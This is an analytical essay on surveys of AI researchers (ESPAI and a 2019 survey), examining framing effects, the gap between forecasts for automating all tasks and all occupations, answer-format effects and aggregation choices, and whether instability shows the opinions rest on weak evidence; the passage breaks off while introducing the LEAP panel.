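# Framing effects and shifting forecasts in surveys of AI researchers, and whether they show that the opinions rest on weak evidence

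## The surveys and the argument drawn from their instability

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a recurring survey of people who publish research at leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, ran it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Respondents estimate when machines will reach various abilities, up to outperforming people at all work, and how good or bad that would be for humanity. The results are widely discussed. By Grace's count, the paper on the 2016 survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

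The researchers' forecast dates depend on how the question is worded, and they have moved a long way in a short time. In 2023, the date by which respondents saw even odds of every occupation being automated was about 70 years later than their date for every task, though the two sound like nearly the same event. Both dates had also moved earlier since the 2022 survey, the task date by 13 years and the occupation date by 48. A natural conclusion is that the researchers have little evidence and that nobody should rely on their forecasts.

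### Who answered, and which questions they got

In the first round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published papers at NIPS (now NeurIPS) or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences. The later rounds followed the same plan with longer mailing lists. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes both the 2022 and 2023 rounds.

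| Round | Dates | Authors invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May to June | NIPS and ICML, 2015 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | June to August | A random half of NeurIPS and ICML authors, 2021 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | October | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI, IJCAI and the journal JMLR, 2022 | 2,778 | 15% |

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team first tested payment by offering a reward to about a thousand randomly chosen authors but not to another thousand. Those offered a reward responded more often, so the team then offered everyone $50 or a donation to charity. The invitations kept the topic vague, and the team's checks found no large bias in who replied.

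The respondents are experts in AI research, but not necessarily in forecasting it. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. The team finds this reassuring because it means that people with a cause to push did not flood the survey. But it also means that most of the forecast dates come from people who had at best a side interest in the question.

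The fourth round went out in 2024. In October 2025, Grace still described its results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. AI Impacts has since published them in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, with a subtitle that ends "sooner than we thought". This suggests that the forecast dates have moved earlier again. AI Impacts also calls this round the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which seems to conflict with its own count of 2,778 for 2023. The dispute over instability developed around the forecasts from the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds.

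Each respondent gets a random subset of the questions, and often only one of several versions of the same question. The 2023 survey produced 1,714 usable answers about the automation of all tasks and 774 about the automation of all occupations. It also covered 39 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry or fine-tuning a language model. Each respondent saw four of these, so each task drew about 250 estimates.

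Random assignment keeps the survey short and also makes it an experiment. Because chance decides who sees which wording, the groups should start with much the same mix of opinions. If their answers differ by more than sampling noise, the wording caused the difference. Such differences appeared in the early rounds, and Grace says in the AI Impacts FAQ that this is why later rounds kept all the versions.

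### What the questions ask

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is the survey's term for the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The 2016 team deliberately made this definition harder to meet than an earlier survey's, under which a machine had to match a typical human in most professions. Grace and colleagues noted at the time that, other things equal, surveys with the easier definition should produce earlier dates.

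An occupation is fully automatable when machines could be built to do it, unaided, better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which this is true of every occupation.

For both questions, the team told respondents to set aside work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether it would be adopted. So if machines could outperform every surgeon at lower cost, surgery would count as automatable even if hospitals, regulators or patients refused to accept them.

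Every question about timing comes in two formats. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents estimate how many years it will take for the milestone to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. In the fixed-years format, they estimate the probability that the milestone will arrive within each of three spans, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last span is 40 years, a mistake from an earlier round that the team kept so that the rounds would stay comparable. Half the respondents get each format, and each person keeps the same format throughout.

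In both formats, respondents give points on the same curve, which shows how their probability for the milestone rises over time. Someone who thinks a milestone has an even chance of arriving within 20 years should write "20 years" beside 50% in the first format and "50%" beside 20 years in the second. The person's opinion should not depend on the format.

### From thousands of answers to one date

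The team takes several steps to reach a headline such as "HLMI by 2047". It first discards any set of probabilities that falls as the years go by, because the chance that something has happened by 2050 cannot be lower than the chance that it has happened by 2040. In 2023, 206 people gave at least one such set.

The team fits a curve to the three points in each remaining answer. The curve comes from the gamma family, a set of smooth curves that start at zero today and climb towards 100%. Two adjustable numbers determine how soon and how steeply the curve climbs. Adjusting two numbers usually can't make the curve match all three points exactly, so it differs slightly from the respondent's answer.

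Then the team averages the curves. If F₁(t) is the first respondent's probability that the milestone arrives by year t, F₂(t) the second's, and so on up to the nth, the aggregate forecast is

F(t) = [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)] / n

and the headline date is the year in which F(t) reaches 50%. Answers in both formats go into the same average.

The headline date may not be any respondent's opinion. If one respondent gives HLMI a 90% chance of arriving by 2040 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50% and 2040 becomes the headline date, even though the first expects HLMI well before then and the second well after. "Researchers expect HLMI by 2047" is therefore loose shorthand for an averaged curve that reaches 50% in that year. The same curve reaches 10% in 2027, a date that appears in fewer headlines.

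The team could have fitted or combined the individual curves differently. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

### Four complaints that are easy to run together

People who call these forecasts unreliable may have any of four things in mind.

One kind of instability is a framing effect, in which answers change with the way a question is phrased even though its substance stays the same. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that respondents given the fixed-years format put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) 34 years away, while those given the fixed-probabilities format put it 17 years away.

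People disagree when they answer the same question differently. Grace and colleagues found that in 2016, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it in 74.

Volatility is change in the forecast for the same event from one survey to the next. For example, the forecast date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey.

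Inaccuracy, finally, is a gap between the forecast and what happens. The 2016 respondents put the even chance of AI writing high-school essays at 2026, and students were handing in essays by ChatGPT in early 2023. (One early arrival can't refute a date at which the respondents saw only even odds. It takes a tally over many milestones to do that.)

The four can easily occur separately. Researchers can disagree by a century even if each of them gives the same answer to every wording, year after year. A forecaster can hold the same view for a decade and be wrong throughout, or change it repeatedly and end up right.

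The survey team measures framing effects and volatility between groups of people. Each respondent sees only one format, and each round goes to a new list of authors. The average was 34 years for one random half of the respondents and 17 for the other, which doesn't show whether any given researcher would give different answers in the two formats. Many probably would, since random assignment rules out most other explanations for a gap of that size. But that is an inference about individuals from group averages, as is any claim that individual researchers changed their minds between 2022 and 2023.

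### The argument

The argument that the researchers have little evidence for their opinions has four steps.

1. The researchers' answers change with features of the question that should not matter, or they move sharply in a short time.
2. Opinions that were well grounded in evidence would do neither.
3. So these opinions are not well grounded in evidence.
4. So they deserve little weight.

Step 1 is a claim about the survey results with two parts, one about framing effects and the other about volatility over a "short time", meaning the fourteen months or so between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Because the parts are joined by "or", a critic of the forecasts could give up one and still make the argument with the other. Step 1 does not cover disagreement or inaccuracy, though people often raise them alongside framing effects and volatility. Someone who points to the gap between 30 years and 74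 is making a different argument, which would need its own premise about what disagreement among experts shows.

Step 2, by contrast, is a general claim about belief, and it would apply just as well to doctors' prognoses or economists' forecasts. Much depends on what "well grounded" means. Here an opinion is well grounded if evidence supports it and the person who holds it used that evidence to form it.

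An opinion about when machines will outdo people at everything may therefore be poorly supported because no good evidence exists, or because the respondent, giving a quarter of an hour to a survey on many topics, did not stop to consult the evidence that does. In their 2017 paper on the first round, Grace and colleagues asked why anyone should expect AI experts to foresee AI progress, and answered that some evidence was available. Individual breakthroughs are hard to predict, but computer hardware had improved at an impressively regular pace over the long run, and so had AI performance in areas such as game playing and computer vision. Experts could use those trends to make forecasts, but the dates they gave don't show whether they did.

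Step 3 follows from the first two. Step 4 also requires the premise that the weight an opinion deserves depends on how well grounded it is. The word "little" needs a comparison, too. Anyone who has to plan for advanced AI will use some guess about when it will arrive, and the researchers' guesses could be poor but no worse than the alternatives.

Grace and colleagues, who ran the survey, accept part of this argument. They count the framing effects as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They reason that if seemingly unimportant changes in a question produce large changes in the responses, even the aggregate answer to any one version is not an accurate guide. They list disagreement as a separate sign of inaccuracy, since when answers differ widely, only a few of them can be near the truth.

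Step 3, though, is more about the evidence behind an opinion than its accuracy, since people can be wrong despite good evidence or right without any. The authors also reject step 4. They argue that averages over many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate in other settings, and that AI researchers' familiarity with the technology puts them among the people best placed to make an informed guess. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace responds to a blunter objection, that even AI experts have no valid technical basis for such predictions. Grace concedes that there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and asks readers to treat them as rough estimates.

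## Automating every task and automating every occupation

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues found that the even-odds date for automating every occupation (FAOL) came more than sixty years after the one for automating every task (HLMI). The 2023 gap, 69 years, is the smallest so far.

| Round | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years | 10% chance of HLMI | 10% chance of FAOL |
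|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 | 2025 | 2036 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 | 2029 | 2050 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 | 2027 | 2037 |

The 10% dates are much closer together, partly because a minority of respondents gave FAOL a high chance of coming early, which raises the average probability in the early years. The median answers to the 2023 questions, which Adamczewski tabulates before any curve fitting, are far apart at every point.

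| Median answer, 2023 | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

So the gap is in the answers themselves, though its exact size is less certain. Respondents asked in the fixed-years format gave no probabilities beyond 50 years, so a date like 2116 depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. A former AI Impacts employee makes this point in a LessWrong post, *High Level Machine Intelligence and Full Automation of Labor*, and is comfortable reading "2116" as "maybe never".

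Most readers only hear about the earlier date. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cite the 2023 results and found seven that reported either forecast. Six gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both.

### Why the two forecasts clash

If an occupation is a complicated task or a bundle of tasks, then once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people (HLMI), they can also do every occupation better and more cheaply (FAOL). So FAOL could not come later than HLMI, though it could come earlier, since some tasks may belong to no occupation.

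Write H for "HLMI has arrived by a given year" and F for "FAOL has arrived by that year". If H guarantees F, the rules of probability require

P(F) = P(H) + P(F without H) ≥ P(H).

A person should give FAOL at least as high a chance of arriving by 2043 as they give HLMI. But the median answers for 20 years ahead were 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. The answers for the longest spans are even harder to reconcile, because the median was 50% for HLMI within 40 years but only 10% for FAOL within 50 years.

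The 2016 respondents also gave FAOL a much lower probability than HLMI. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists median probabilities of 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for FAOL within 20 years, a thousandfold difference.

The researchers' answers are therefore incoherent as a group, but each individual's views could still be coherent, because different people answered the two questions. Someone who gave HLMI a 30% chance might have given FAOL 40% if asked about both.

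Because the questions were assigned at random, the survey can be used to estimate how many researchers would have given clashing answers. Among those with the fixed-years format in 2023, at least half of the FAOL group gave a chance of 2% or less for 20 years ahead, and about 85% of the HLMI group gave 4% or more. Given the random assignment, both shares should hold for the researchers as a whole, up to sampling error. The two shares add up to 135%, so at least 35% of the researchers would have given both answers. The fixed-probabilities format yields the same minimum, since about 85% of the HLMI group put even odds within 50 years and at least half of the FAOL group put them 70 or more years away.

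That 35% is a minimum, and the true share could be much higher. But it describes how people would have answered the two questions in separate surveys. A researcher who saw both questions together might notice the conflict and change an answer. If the researcher took the questions to be about different things, the answers may not conflict at all.

### The proviso about disruption

In the questionnaire, the team told the HLMI group, but not the FAOL group, to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". Someone who expects a war or a collapse to halt research could therefore give HLMI an early date and FAOL a late one without inconsistency.

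It is possible to work out how likely the disruption would have to be. Let N stand for "no major disruption in the next 20 years". The HLMI group estimated the chance of H given N, and the FAOL group estimated the chance of F outright. If HLMI brings FAOL with it, then

P(F) ≥ P(H given N) × P(N).

With the median answers, 2% has to be at least 30% times P(N), so P(N) can be no more than about 7%. A typical respondent would therefore have to think a major disruption to science is at least 93% likely within 20 years. The mean answers (12.3% for FAOL and 34.7% for HLMI) lower this to about 65%, but it would still be surprising if researchers in the field believed this and didn't mention it.

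The LessWrong post reaches the same conclusion by considering what the disruption could be. Climate catastrophe, nuclear war and a pandemic much worse than COVID all seem too unlikely on this timescale to explain the gap. A successful campaign to pause AI would count as one, but the main group behind such a campaign did not exist in 2016, when the gap was already there. The author also doubts that most respondents read closely enough to notice the missing clause. The proviso may account for a few years of the gap, but it can't account for most of it.

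### Whether a task and an occupation are the same kind of thing

Grace and colleagues have always regarded the two questions as closely related, and called them "logically similar" in their paper on the 2016 round. Adamczewski treats them as two framings of one question and merges the answers into a single estimate. According to the LessWrong post, Grace meant "task" to be very general, so that any occupation would count as one. In the FAOL question, the team used "carry out the task" to mean doing an occupation, which supports this.

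If that is how respondents understood it, the gap is a framing effect, and a huge one. The fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats for HLMI gave dates 17 years apart in 2023, so the researchers are sensitive to wording, but the change from tasks to occupations moved their date four times as far. Calling the gap a framing effect also doesn't explain how the wording produced it. Perhaps "machine intelligence" makes an AI researcher think of the next few years of research, while "full automation of labor" makes them think of the whole economy.

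The other view is that respondents reasonably took the questions to be about different events. In the preprint of the 2023 paper, Grace and colleagues concede that the relationship between tasks and occupations is "debatable". One event could happen without the other in several ways.

A task may sound narrow and well specified, such as translating a document or writing code. Many occupations also involve duties that nobody could write down in advance, such as noticing that a project is going wrong or working out what a client really wants. On that reading, an AI system might do every "task" long before it could do every job. This is close to the best guess in the LessWrong post, whose author thinks the explanation has something to do with what people imagine a task to be.

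Economists also distinguish tasks from occupations, for their own reasons. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) begins with accounting clerks and inventory clerks, whose occupations looked remarkably similar forty years ago and seemed equally likely to disappear in the computer era, but then fared differently. So a list of a job's tasks may be a poor guide to how computers will affect the job. But this is a fact about labor markets, which the survey team told respondents to set aside. It doesn't show that a machine could do every task of an inventory clerk better than a person and still be worse at the occupation.

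One objection to separating tasks from occupations in this way is that noticing a project is going wrong is also something people do at work, so "every task" should include it. A commenter on the LessWrong post makes this objection, arguing that "all tasks" covers all decision making, whether managerial, political or strategic. The commenter seems right about the literal wording. But people rushing through a survey don't always answer the literal question, and it would be harsh to call them incoherent for reading "task" the way most people use it.

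It is also easy to find a distinction between the questions after seeing the results. The people who wrote the questions and tested them on researchers call the gap surprising. If the difference in meaning were obvious enough to justify a seventy-year gap, somebody would probably have objected to the questions in 2016.

The preprint includes two more specific suggestions that the published version leaves out, both based on the team's experience testing the questions. One is that respondents think of physical work when they read about occupations but forget it when they read about tasks. If so, their forecasts for FAOL would depend on when they expect robotics to be ready.

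The respondents' other answers count against this. Before the FAOL question, each named an occupation they expected to be among the last that machines could take over. The most common categories in 2023 were computer and mathematical work (91 answers), the sciences (77), healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, entertainment and media (39). Some healthcare work takes skilled hands, but most of this list is office, laboratory or creative work. If robotics were the main obstacle, one would expect plumbers and electricians near the top. Everyone in the FAOL group also rated the same four occupations, and they expected AI researcher to be automated last, after surgeon.

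The preprint also suggests that respondents took FAOL to mean that employers would actually have replaced all workers. This would explain a long delay, since people may keep human doctors and judges for generations after machines can do their work. But respondents would have had to ignore the survey's instructions. They had read "Think feasibility, not adoption" in the definition of an automatable occupation. In 2016, according to AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, they also read "Remember to consider feasibility, not adoption" in a question just before FAOL.

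They would also have to expect a strange future in which machines can do every job better and more cheaply, but employers keep hiring people for more than fifty years. The commenter on the LessWrong post gives a reason to doubt this: a firm that automates everything except its chief executive still has a human bottleneck, and a rival that automates the chief executive too may drive it out of the market. But this argument is about what will happen, and AI researchers may not have thought it through.

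Adamczewski used the fitted curves to plot the probabilities of FAOL by 2080 and by 2100 and found two large clusters, one near 0% and one near 100%. The HLMI answers never split so sharply. Some respondents may have read FAOL as roughly the same thing as HLMI while others imagined something much harder. But the split could also be explained if they all read the question alike and disagreed about whether any occupation would remain unautomated.

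### Rating occupations first

The FAOL group also answered a series of other questions first. They estimated when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to become automatable and estimated a date for that. The HLMI group had no such series of questions.

Support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, gives a reason why this could matter. In their account, people judge the probability of a description of an event, and not of the event itself. Each description has a certain amount of support in the person's mind, meaning the strength of the evidence that it brings to mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is

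P(A rather than B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)],

where s(A) is the support for A. The important claim is that "unpacking" a description into its parts tends to raise its total support, because the parts remind people of possibilities that they had overlooked or make those possibilities more vivid. People who judge the chance that someone died of natural causes, for instance, tend to give a lower figure than the sum they reach when they judge heart disease, cancer and other natural causes one by one.

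The alternative to machines being able to do every occupation by 2043 is that they will still be unable to do at least one. That alternative is vague on its own, but the FAOL group had just considered surgeons and AI researchers and had tried to think of the hardest occupation they could. These specific cases gave "not yet" more support, which lowered the judged chance of FAOL. For the HLMI group, the possibility that machines would still be unable to do at least one task remained abstract.

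The medians from 2016 show how closely the FAOL answers follow the answer just before them.

| Median answer, 2016 | Years until a 50% chance | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 13.5 | 60% |
| Surgeon | 30 | 20% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 1% |
| An occupation among the last | 100 | 0% |
| FAOL | 90 | 0.01% |
| HLMI (other respondents) | 40 | 10% |

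For FAOL, respondents seem to have more or less repeated the date they gave for an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. They were largely right to, because anyone who expects one occupation to take a century to automate can't consistently expect all occupations to be automated sooner. But the median for FAOL is ten years earlier than the median for that last occupation, even though the same people were asked both questions. Some of them must have contradicted themselves, unless enough skipped one of the questions to shift the median.

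The FAOL group had to look for the bottleneck before answering, which is a sensible way to assess a claim about every occupation, so its late date is better founded than one might expect. If the HLMI group had searched for the hardest task, it might have given later dates too. The 2023 survey offers some evidence for this. Its forecast gave even odds of HLMI after 24 years, but a separate question put even odds of an AI system solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, after 27 years, even though HLMI is supposed to cover every task. However, few of the people who answered about HLMI had rated the mathematics task beforehand, and the LessWrong post adds that nobody knew whether humans could solve such problems at all. Support theory doesn't settle which date is better, because people who unpack a possibility may remember what they had neglected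 or may give too much weight to whatever they have listed.

Unpacking probably explains only part of the difference. If support for "all of them" stayed the same, support for "not yet" would have to grow 21-fold to lower the median chance from 30% to 2%. Effects in laboratory experiments are usually far smaller, although those experiments rarely ask people to name the hardest case and give a date for it.

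Another difficulty is that in 2016 the FAOL group gave the occupation of AI researcher a median of 50 years, later than the 40 years that others gave for every task. The two groups' forecasts therefore differed before the FAOL group had to name one of the last occupations, and they differed over a job that involves little physical work. The respondents know this job better than any other, so they could easily think of parts of it that AI systems could not do. Or they may have thought of it as more than a set of tasks.

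A survey by Toby Walsh partly tests whether thinking about occupations is enough to push dates back. According to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, respondents classified 70 occupations by whether each was at risk of automation before giving dates for HLMI. If thinking about occupations were enough, they should have given late dates. Grace and colleagues report that the median dates for a 50% chance of HLMI were 2061 for Walsh's AI experts and 2065 for his roboticists, compared with 2057 for their own respondents on the nearest equivalent question. Walsh's medians are much closer to the other HLMI answers than to the FAOL median of 90 years.

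The check is only partial because Walsh's respondents gave yes-or-no answers about the occupations and did not have to pick one of the last to be automated or estimate when that would happen. Grace and colleagues describe Walsh's HLMI question as almost identical to theirs, but it asked what "a computer" could do, which may have led people to leave out physical work. Walsh's result still suggests that a long list of jobs is not enough by itself to add decades to forecasts.

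The 2023 survey contains another hint that thinking about particulars doesn't always lead to late dates. Respondents reported how long they had worked in their area of AI and how much of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. If progress continued at the rate each respondent reported, the median time to human-level performance would be 19 years. That is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far below the 93 for FAOL, even though respondents were thinking about the field they knew best. The comparison is loose, because human-level performance in one area of research is a lower bar than human-level performance on every task.

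A related idea in the LessWrong post is that people may have taken the sample tasks as typical of "all tasks" and the sample occupations as typical of "all occupations", and that the sample tasks happened to be easier. This would require the HLMI group to have seen the sample tasks first, as the post says they did. But in their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues list HLMI at the start and the narrow tasks near the end, and say that respondents got the questions in roughly that order. The gap that year was 77 years, so seeing the sample tasks first can't have been necessary to produce it.

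### An experiment that would separate the explanations

The FAOL question differs from the HLMI question in its wording, its preliminary questions and its lack of a proviso. These differences always appeared together in the published surveys, so random assignment shows that their combination changed the answers, but not which of them did.

An experiment could vary the parts separately by giving each respondent either the HLMI or the FAOL question, with or without the occupation questions beforehand, and with or without the proviso. The 2023 survey collected 2,488 usable answers to the two questions, so a survey of the same size could put about 310 people in each of the eight groups. Another group would answer both questions, half of them in each order, and then say whether they thought one event could happen without the other.

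| Explanation | What should close most of the gap |
|---|---|
| The disruption proviso | Attaching it to both questions or to neither |
| The occupation questions | Asking them before both questions or before neither |
| Different meanings of "task" | Stating that every occupation counts as a task, including its physical and loosely defined parts |
| The wording alone | None of these, but people who see both questions together would bring their answers into line |

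The group asked both questions would reveal the most about individuals. Some people might give FAOL a later date, read that HLMI seems to imply it, and stand by their answer with a reason. Their view would be coherent, and they would understand the words differently. Others would presumably correct themselves, which would suggest they had never connected the two events. But this group's answers would be hard to interpret on their own, because people who see two similar questions side by side tend to assume the survey team wants two different answers.

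There doesn't seem to be a published experiment of this kind. The surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023 gave each person one question or the other, and the LessWrong post suggests trying both on the same people. Some evidence may already exist, though, because the 2022 questionnaire (AI Impacts, 2022) had two optional boxes right after the FAOL question, one for comments on how respondents had interpreted the questions and one for the considerations that had mattered to them. Reading those comments could be a first step towards finding out whether respondents were thinking of robots, employers or the hardest job they could name.

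## How answer formats and statistical choices change the dates

The questions about tasks and occupations use different words, but the survey's two answer formats use the same words and change only what respondents fill in. Even so, changing the format in 2023 moved the 50% date for HLMI from 17 years away to 34. A researcher should understand "every task" the same way in either format, so differences in interpretation can't explain the gap.

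The doubling appears in the raw medians from Adamczewski, before any curve fitting. HLMI becomes 50% likely after 20 years in the fixed-probabilities format and after 40 years in the fixed-years format. At 20 years, where the two groups can be compared directly, the median probability is 50% in the first format and 30% in the second.

The same thing happens with an ordinary job. The median respondent in the fixed-years group gave a 50% chance that machines could do a retail salesperson's work by 2043. But about 85% of the fixed-probabilities group thought the chance would reach 50% by that year. Grace and colleagues found later dates with the fixed-years format in their 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys.

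*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports the same effect in a separate 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers. Respondents forecast a slightly easier milestone, when machines do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The fixed-probabilities format shortened forecasts by 57%, which would reduce a forecast of 34 years to about 15. In a model that also included respondents' backgrounds, format was the only factor with a significant effect.

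### Why the format might matter

One possible cause is anchoring, the tendency of estimates to move towards a number people have just seen. Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of the United Nations' members were African countries. The median guess was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. Respondents may take the time spans in the fixed-years format as a hint about what the survey team considers reasonable, while the fixed-probabilities format gives no years.

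But an anchor should pull distant dates closer as well as push near ones away. The fixed-probabilities group gave FAOL a 50% chance of arriving within 70 years. The fixed-years group saw no dates beyond 50 years, so anchoring should have made its answers earlier. They were, if anything, later. The median chance of FAOL reached 10% at 50 years in the fixed-years group and at 40 years in the fixed-probabilities group.

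People also tend to spread probability evenly over the intervals a form offers. The time spans in the HLMI question divide the future into four intervals, so an even spread would give cumulative probabilities of 25%, 50% and 75%. The actual medians were lower, at 10%, 30% and 50%. A pull towards an even spread would therefore have made the fixed-years dates earlier, so it can't explain why they were later.

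Another possibility is that the fixed-probabilities format more or less requires respondents to assume that the milestone will arrive. They have to name a year by which FAOL is 90% likely, even if they doubt it will ever be. Some wrote enormous numbers, so the mean answer was about a million years, although the median was 100. Others may have written an ordinary-looking year or skipped the question, and either would make the group's dates earlier. This can't be the whole explanation, because more than a quarter of the fixed-years group were certain that machines could do a retail salesperson's job by 2073, and the two formats still produced different forecasts for that job.

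People may be reluctant to write a high probability next to a date, and writing "15 years" next to a 90% that someone else supplied may feel like less of a commitment. That would fit the HLMI and retail answers, but it is a guess. An experiment could test it against anchoring by offering some people spans of 5, 10 and 20 years and others spans of 20, 50 and 100.

Some research bears on which format to trust. In *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, Zhu, Petrov and colleagues asked 1,147 people recruited online to forecast quantities such as the dollar's value in rubles on a given day. In the quantile format, which resembles fixed probabilities, people gave the values they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of being at or below. In the probability format, which resembles fixed years, they divided 100% probability among five ranges of values.

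The team then checked whether people who forecast well in some surveys also did so in others. Accuracy in the first and last forecasting surveys had a correlation of 0.58 in the quantile format and 0.26 in the probability format. Accuracy in the three middle surveys explained 66% of the variation in accuracy in the first and last surveys with quantiles, and 17% with probabilities.

If this carried over to AI researchers, it would favor the fixed-probabilities format and therefore the earlier HLMI date. That would be weak support, though, because a reliable measure can still be inaccurate, like a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too high. The two formats also needed different scoring rules. In the team's simulations, scores in the probability format bunched together whenever the outcome was unsurprising, which makes good and bad forecasters harder to tell apart. Some people also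 gave incoherent answers in the quantile format, with values that fell where they should have risen.

### From three points to a date

Adamczewski reanalyzed the 2023 answers, varying one step at a time, which shows how much of a headline date comes from the analyst.

He began with the gamma curves, which usually miss at least one of a respondent's three points. He judged the fit extremely poor for more than 15% of the fixed-probabilities answers he examined. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which turns odds of 9 to 1 into several thousand to 1.

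The trouble comes from the rule for choosing the curve. The survey team minimized the squared error

(p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + (p₃ − q₃)²,

where each p is a probability from the respondent and each q is the curve's value at the same point. Under this rule, a miss of five percentage points counts the same everywhere. But going from 94% to 99% makes failure six times less likely, while going from 50% to 55% barely changes the outlook. Adamczewski tried a rule that penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, then other families of curves, and finally curves of his own design that pass through all three points. (The method behind those is proprietary, but he has published the fitted curves.)

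None of this changed the combined forecast much. Adamczewski doesn't fully understand why, though he suggests that most of the original fits were good enough.

The method of combining the curves matters more. Suppose five researchers give FAOL chances of 0%, 2%, 5%, 90% and 100% by 2060. The mean is 39% and the median is 5%. Because a few confident optimists can raise the mean early on and a few confident sceptics can hold it down later, the median starts below the mean and eventually overtakes it for every milestone that Adamczewski plotted.

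A third option is to average the odds, by multiplying all n answers' odds together and taking the nth root. This responds more to extreme answers. For two people who say 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the odds method gives 3.2%. If the first person says 0.1% instead, the mean falls only to 5.05%, while the odds method gives 1.0%. Adamczewski couldn't apply it directly, because a single answer of 0% makes the result zero, unless someone else has answered 100%, in which case the result is undefined. When he capped the answers at 10% and 90%, the odds method roughly reproduced the ordinary mean, so the survey team's method in effect treats someone who says 1% much like someone who says 10%.

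Adamczewski's last change was to merge the HLMI and FAOL answers.

| Answers used | Method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Mean, gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL | Mean, gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both, equally weighted | Median, exact curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The move from 2047 to 2073 comes mostly from merging the two questions. When they are kept separate, Adamczewski's settings give 50% dates very similar to the survey team's. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that the 50% date in their 2019 data hardly changed when they replaced the mean with a method that uses medians. The choice of method matters more at the ends of the curve. The merged forecast reaches 80% in 2103, earlier than either forecast that uses the mean, even though half of its answers are about FAOL.

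The 2073 date also depends on how much weight each question gets. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question as the FAOL question, so Adamczewski resampled the FAOL answers to make the two count equally. Without resampling, about 69% of the answers would be about HLMI, and the date would be earlier.

It is unclear what 2073 is a forecast of. If the two questions describe the same event, averaging the answers makes sense only if the two wordings mislead people by similar amounts in opposite directions, and there is no particular reason to think they do. If the questions describe different events, 2073 is a forecast of neither. Adamczewski defends the average mainly on practical grounds, arguing that readers will remember one number anyway and that so far it has nearly always been the early one. He also points out that the survey team already merges the two answer formats, so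 anyone who objects on principle to merging different framings should object to 2047 as well.

He says he has moderate confidence that merging the questions is an improvement, but very low confidence that using the median is. Zhang and colleagues view medians more favorably, citing evidence that their median method produces more accurate forecasts and is less sensitive to outliers.

The 2110 in the table should match the 2116 that Grace and colleagues published, since both come from fitting gamma curves and taking the mean. Adamczewski quotes 2116 elsewhere in his analysis and doesn't explain the difference. He rewrote the code from scratch, so small differences in fitting or in which answers he kept could be responsible. The averaged curve rises slowly, taking 59 years to go from 20% to 50% and then more than 700 to reach 80%, so a six-year gap around 2110 corresponds to about three percentage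 points at most.

### A panel asked to predict its own votes

Survey teams can also mistakenly report responses as answers to a question they didn't ask. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, began a monthly survey called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in 2025. LEAP's panelists include AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

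In the first wave, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. Under slow progress, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. Under rapid progress, AI surpasses every freelance programmer and writes Pulitzer-quality books. The institute reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble the rapid scenario.

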